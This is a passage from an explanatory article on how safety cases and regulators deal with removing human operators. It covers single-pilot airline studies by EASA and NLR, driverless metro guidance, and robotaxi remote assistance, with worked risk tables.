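One reply is to make looking for possible flaws part of the method. A defeater is a reason why a claim or the reasoning behind it might be wrong, like the observations in the right-hand column of the drone table. In Assurance 2.0, the approach behind *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), engineers actively search for defeaters and record how they dealt with each one.

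This helps, but the engineers who wrote the argument may list only the defeaters they can answer. Sivakumar and colleagues add that researchers use terms such as doubt, defeater and uncertainty inconsistently, and that existing notations may not capture every kind of gap. Someone who gains nothing if the case succeeds should look for the defeaters instead. SACE suggests that people from a different organisation may need to review the design of a high-risk system, and the operator argument should be reviewed in a similar way. Operators should take part too, since they are more likely to know that dispatchers phone them during launches.

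### Thin evidence that safety cases work

Researchers have published many methods for building safety cases but much less evidence that the methods make systems safer. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019) surveys reusable design and argument patterns and finds a lack of research on how they improve safety claims. Sivakumar and colleagues report that researchers sometimes test argument patterns only on simple examples, such as part of a case for a simplified airbag controller. Researchers who propose methods for machine learning often don't publish a complete safety case, which makes their work hard to check.

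*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes Alves and colleagues, who considered an assurance case "the most suitable method" for organising the arguments and evidence about increasingly autonomous systems. Several standards and regulators also recommend or require safety cases. This adoption shows that people find the method useful or necessary, but it doesn't show that the method prevents accidents.

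If a safety case doesn't state the operator's part, that part often remains an unstated assumption. Writing down that operators must respond within 40 seconds lets a company measure whether they do, which is useful even without proof that safety cases reduce accidents overall. But the company has to make the measurements, because otherwise a neat diagram could give people more confidence than the evidence justifies.

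Researchers could test part of this without waiting for accidents by giving two groups of reviewers the same drone operation with the same planted flaws, such as a display that shows a degraded battery as full. One group would get a safety case with defeaters and the other an ordinary safety report, and the researchers would count the flaws each group found.

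## What is lost or must be replaced when the operator is removed

A company that removes its operator faces a replacement problem, which has three steps:

1. List the operator's duties, including the unwritten ones.
2. Assign each duty to a machine, another person or nobody.
3. Show that the overall risk has not risen.

On a driverless metro, for example, sensors can check that the doors have closed, and a controller can talk to a frightened passenger over an intercom. If there are doors along the platform edge, the company can decide that no one needs to watch for people on the track. But any of the driver's duties that no one listed will also be left unassigned.

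Showing that the overall risk has not risen is hard because few companies have measured how well people did each duty.

### The human filter pitfall

Koopman, Kane and Black describe the mistake of basing tests of automation on the situations in which people most often crash as the human filter pitfall. Crash records contain little about situations that people handle easily, some of which may be hard for a machine.

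Suppose a city's drivers have 100 crashes a year in two kinds of situation, and a company tests its automation only on the one that causes most of them:

| | Times a year | Crashes with human drivers | Crashes with automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning across oncoming traffic | 1 million | 90 | 0 |
| Passing a parked lorry | 100 million | 10 | 200 |
| Total | | 100 | 200 |

The automation never fails at the turns that cause 90% of human crashes, so it passes the test. But it hits one in every 500,000 parked lorries, while people hit one in every ten million, so total crashes double.

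The service record of existing equipment can mislead engineers in the same way. Koopman and colleagues describe a hypothetical automatic emergency brake that works poorly on tight bends. Drivers usually slow down for these bends, so the weakness rarely shows. A self-driving car that relied on the same brake and took the bends faster would expose it. Testing on a large sample of ordinary driving would help, and so would studying how drivers keep it uneventful.

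### One pilot instead of two

European rules already let one airline pilot nap for up to 45 minutes during the cruise while the other flies. Manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot flies alone for two hours or more while the other sleeps. A possible later step is to have a single pilot from takeoff to landing.

EASA commissioned a study, led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, of whether either arrangement could be as safe as flying with two pilots. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, went through the cruise one situation at a time, from routine radio calls to engine failures. The second pilot's main duties, and the problems with replacing them, were:

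| Second pilot's duty | Possible replacement | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that the other pilot is ill or drowsy | Cameras, activity monitors, visits from cabin crew | No available system detects partial incapacitation as well as a colleague does |
| Checking the other pilot's actions and decisions | Automated checks, self-checking | Software can check only predictable tasks, and people can miss their own mistakes |
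| Sharing the work when something fails | More automation, waking the other pilot | Grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes |
| Taking over during a toilet break | None while the other pilot sleeps | Healthy pilots go about every two hours on average |

For the first duty, a replacement can be much worse than a second pilot. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated. If a flight attendant checks every 15 minutes instead, a sudden collapse goes unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average. The attendant could also miss subtler signs, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew. A camera can monitor the pilot constantly but can't question one who seems confused.

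Some emergencies leave no time for a sleeping pilot to wake up fully. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. Rutten and colleagues could not establish whether the pilot could wake up, realise what was happening and put on a mask in that time.

Other duties were easier to give up. Listening to other crews on the radio, for example, adds little to pilots' awareness of the situation during the cruise. A display could present much of the same information more reliably, and the sleeping pilot could review it after waking.

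#### What happened in the simulators

Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator. Each crew flew one scenario in which a passenger became seriously ill and another in which two hydraulic systems failed. The captain left the cockpit to "rest" and the copilot flew alone. When the copilot called for help, the captain returned about two minutes later but was supposed to only observe until 15 minutes after the call, to simulate recovery from sleep.

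In eight of the 18 runs, the copilot decided to divert without waiting for the captain to be back on duty, and in four of those the crew later chose a different airport. These totals come from the summary of results, but the accounts of the two scenarios describe only six such decisions and two changes of airport, possibly because they exclude decisions copilots made after the captain returned but before the 15 minutes were up.

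One copilot headed for Lisbon, overlooking that strong crosswinds had closed the airport. He noticed the mistake while explaining his decision to the captain, and the crew diverted to Faro. The captain had helped simply by listening. A designer who listed the other pilot's duty as "check the chosen airport" could automate that check and still lose this benefit. Some copilots who were alone partly made up for the lack of a listener by talking through the problem aloud.

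The lone pilots' workload varied widely. On a scale from 0 to 10, the median rating for mental demand was 4.0 in the medical scenario and 7.9 after the first hydraulic failure. Ratings after that failure ranged from 0, given by two copilots, to 10, given by two others. One copilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot just after the first failure and noticed only because the disconnection set off another alarm.

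The procedure also asked captains to watch a colleague struggle for 15 minutes before helping, but in six of the nine hydraulic runs they stepped in sooner. They hadn't slept, so they had little reason to wait, but several pilots said a fixed waiting period would be unrealistic in real operations too. Copilots said they might hesitate to wake a captain without a good reason. In the medical scenario, five of the nine didn't do so until a doctor on board asked for an immediate diversion.

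In a smaller experiment, Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia”*, let the resting pilots sleep. They put five crews in an A320 simulator, starting at six in the morning after a short night. In three crews, the captain had to wake the copilot early because the destination airport had closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews faced the same fire well after the copilot's nap.

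The newly woken crews pressed the fire button after 1.0 minute on average, compared with 0.9 minutes for the others. But one of the woken copilots didn't feel fit to act, and the captain had to check his own actions. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, although they weren't allowed their usual coffee and snacks during the experiment. Some also moved about less than they wanted to, to avoid waking the copilot.

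These results can reveal problems but not how often they would occur. The A350 tests had no comparison group with two pilots on duty throughout, so they can't show how many of the poor decisions an ordinary crew would have avoided. The fire test compared only three crews with two, and the airport closure had already woken the copilots before the fire began.

#### EASA's conclusion and the responses

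EASA concluded in 2025 that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate, with current cockpits and within the limits of the research, that cruising with one pilot would be as safe as today's operations. This doesn't prove that cruising with one pilot would be more dangerous. Manufacturers hadn't given the researchers details of their planned systems, so the study couldn't assess how well those systems would work. It was still reasonable to put the burden of proof on those who want to remove a safeguard.

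EASA now wants evidence that "smart cockpit" technology is beneficial on flights with two pilots before it considers smaller crews. This is safer than removing a pilot first, but it risks the human filter pitfall: if the two pilots keep resolving problems early, the technology may earn an excellent record without having to handle them. Engineers would need to record what the system would have done at each point and compare that with what the pilots did. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that the agency had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030.

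In 2022, Airbus told the project that its design would aim to detect incapacitation, reduce workload, help with failures and allow a safe toilet break. After the study, AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) reported that Airbus was expected to continue its research.

Pilots' unions welcomed the finding and went further. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, told the UN's aviation organisation that automation can't make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety. *Safety Starts With 2*, from the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), describes smaller crews as "cost-cutting sold as innovation" and calls for at least two pilots at every stage of every flight. The unions have jobs to protect, but the study supports several of their specific concerns, though it doesn't show that no future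 cockpit could address them. The study also found that one-pilot cruising shouldn't be expected to bring any economic benefit unless regulators let crews work longer shifts.

The US FAA recently tightened a crew rule by ending a 40-year single-pilot exemption that affected about 1,250 small business jets (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*).

#### One pilot for the whole flight

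When an aircraft has only one pilot from takeoff to landing, there is no second pilot who can be woken to take over if that pilot is incapacitated. *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US accident data from 1980 to 1989. In charter and similar commercial flying, 32 cases of pilot incapacitation led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot landed safely every time. Charter aircraft of that period had far less automation than a modern airliner, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of a second pilot than of the risk of a new design.

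Rutten and colleagues considered three kinds of replacement for that second pilot:

- A trained member of staff on board could take over, but would have to be on every flight and stay in practice.
- A pilot on the ground could supervise several aircraft and help when needed. This would require a secure and reliable radio link, and the ground pilot could be bored for hours and then suddenly overloaded.
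- Automation could take over, but it would have to detect incapacitation almost instantly near the ground, choose an airport and land.

They concluded that an aircraft safe enough for one pilot would in practice have to be able to fly itself. The pilot would mainly monitor it and make decisions in unforeseen situations, which is the job Bainbridge warned about, and would have no colleague to share the work.

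### Automation that can't give up

An autopilot can disconnect when it reaches its limits because a pilot is there to take over. If automation replaces the pilot, it has nobody to hand control to and has to keep trying to save the aircraft, even in situations its designers never considered. Alves and colleagues called this the "never give up" problem.

The standard example of operators improvising is United 232, whose crew steered with the throttles after losing all hydraulics. They had no procedure for this but kept the aircraft in the air for about 44 minutes, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived. An automated pilot that only followed procedures would almost immediately have had none that applied.

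NASA later developed software that controls an aircraft using engine thrust alone, and in 1995 a test pilot used it to land an MD-11, a large three-engine airliner. Automation can therefore do what that crew did, perhaps more smoothly, but engineers wrote the software after learning from the accident that it was needed. A replacement for the crew would also have to handle failures that nobody has anticipated.

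Automation that improvises is hard to certify, because certification normally requires evidence that a system works under stated conditions, and improvisation matters most outside them. Designers could allow the automation to improvise only after every tested response had failed, when trying something untested would add little risk. But the automation would have to recognise that point reliably, since a false reading could lead it to abandon a normal flight and try something untested.

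### Trains without staff on board

Metros have more experience of working without a driver than airlines do. The Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024) covers passenger trains that run with no staff on board, the highest grade of automation. The British regulator expects the new system to perform at least as well as one with drivers and signallers. Its guidance replaces much of the driver's work:

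| Work a driver used to do | What the regulator expects instead |
|---|---|
| Watching the track ahead | Obstacle detection, where necessary and reasonably practicable |
| Noticing a derailment | Automatic detection and braking |
| Checking that nobody is caught at the doors | Sensors that keep the train still until the doors are clear |
| Noticing slippery rails | Automatic detection and a warning to controllers |
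| Talking to passengers in an emergency | A two-way voice link in every carriage, and cameras that show controllers where an alarm came from |
| Leading an evacuation | A prepared plan at least as effective as having staff on board |

A good driver allows for the longer stopping distance at higher speeds without calculating it. Without a driver, the obstacle detection system must detect obstacles further ahead as the train speeds up. A train that slows by 1 metre per second every second needs 50 metres to stop from 36 km/h, but 200 metres from 72 km/h.

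Some of the replacements for the driver are procedures, which leave a good deal of work for other people. If unattended trains haven't run for more than 24 hours, the railway operator must check for obstacles by sending either a train without passengers or an attended train along the whole line. Staff must check that nobody is left on board before a train goes to a depot. After obstacle detection has stopped a train, a competent person must record the suspected cause and confirm that it is safe to continue.

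Unusually, the regulator also asks companies to consider work that drivers did only because they were there. Its examples are noticing track defects, infrastructure failures and severe weather, and responding to how people behave. It suggests on-train sensors or cameras at critical places as possible substitutes. These must also be at least as good as the driver, but the regulator doesn't say how good drivers are at noticing defects. Measurement could sensibly start with the drivers who told Fisher and Chung that they could feel the condition of the track.

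Metros have often removed a hazard rather than automate its detection. Glasgow's Subway added platform-edge barriers, along with new trains, signalling and a control centre, in an upgrade meant to allow unattended trains. Paris fitted platform doors when it converted Line 1, which has been fully driverless since 2012. Nuremberg instead chose sensors that detect people on the track at stations. London's Docklands Light Railway, which opened in 1987, was designed to be driverless but kept an attendant on board.

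Main lines are harder to automate because they have level crossings, fallen trees and trespassers can be on the track, and a railway can't put barriers along all of it. *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Foreste, Viacava et al., 2025) examines a European design for automated main-line trains. It lists existing protections that could limit the harm if the driving software failed, such as the system that keeps a train from going too fast. Engineers had designed these protections for trains with drivers, so the researchers reassessed how well each would work without one.

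The designers had assumed that the driving software needed only the lowest and cheapest safety integrity level. Foreste and colleagues could not confirm that this was enough. They also needed more information about how staff would couple and uncouple trains, handle emergencies and communicate with passengers. An earlier project had identified some of the problems with the driving software, but its safety experts had little contact with the designers, and several gaps remained in the next version.

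DB Cargo, the freight company of Germany's national railway, kept test drivers on board during a trial of automated driving, and they intervened. Each intervention in a trial like this is a chance to find a duty that the specification left out, if someone asks the driver what prompted it.

### Robotaxis and their remote staff

Robotaxis still depend on people after the driver is removed. Waymo's cars can send requests for help to remote staff in unclear situations, such as when a street is blocked. The staff answer questions or suggest a path, while the car continues to drive itself. Other employees move stranded cars, clean the fleet and help after crashes. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

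Remote assistance works only if few cars need help at once. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars could treat these junctions as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation first. So many cars asked at the same time that answers were delayed, and the stationary cars added to the congestion. Human drivers in 3,000 cars would have made many mistakes that evening, but they could have proceeded without waiting for answers from a shared remote staff of 70.

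Some companies keep a person in the car at first. When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, an employee sat in the passenger seat and could stop the car. In January 2026, Tesla began offering some rides without an employee in the car. A monitor in the passenger seat can step in faster than remote staff but can't easily steer around a hazard.

A federal order that NHTSA issued in 2021 and amended in 2025 requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. It doesn't require them to report how often remote staff helped a car, how long they took, or what the car would have done without them. Remote staff could therefore be making their own implicit safety contributions that regulators never see.

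Removing the driver from a car can leave safety duties unfilled, including some that few drivers would think of as driving skills. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but its software misjudged the collision and then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Most drivers would know not to move a car with someone underneath it.

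#### What crash comparisons can show

Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse. This is strong evidence for removing the driver, at least on the roads where these cars operate. The comparison also avoids part of the replacement problem, because if losing some unlisted duty had caused many serious crashes, they would have shown up in the total.

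The crash rate is for the whole service, so the comparison can't show which duties the automation performs well or what the remote staff contribute. It also leaves out harm that doesn't involve a crash, such as delaying a fire engine. It provides little evidence about deaths, because at the average US rate of about 1.26 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in fewer than one over the same distance. A duty that matters once in a billion miles could be missing without affecting the figures.

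### When removing the operator makes a system safer

Removing drivers also removes their mistakes. Automation doesn't drink, fall asleep or look at a phone. Whether this outweighs what people contributed depends partly on a number that is hard to measure. Suppose the drivers on a network cause ten serious accidents in a decade and prevent others. The automation that replaces them causes two and prevents 95% of the accidents that the drivers would have prevented:

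| Accidents the drivers prevented | Accidents with drivers | Accidents with automation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2 + 5 = 7 |
| 300 | 10 | 2 + 15 = 17 |

The automation is equally good in both cases, and the drivers have the same accident record. Whether the change helps depends only on how many accidents the drivers prevented without anyone recording it.

Road traffic is a favourable case for automation because human drivers crash often, so there is a lot of error to remove and a company can collect enough crash data to check the result. Metros have a different advantage, which is that many of the hazards drivers used to watch for can be physically removed.

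Airliners have neither advantage. If the existing design has one fatal accident in five million flights, a new design would need about 15 million flights without a fatal accident to show, at 95% confidence, that it was no worse. That is around seven months of the world's commercial jet flights at the average rate for 2007 to 2016, and many years of flying for a single new type. Airlines can't wait that long to learn which duties the second pilot performed, so designers have to identify and test those duties before they remove the pilot.
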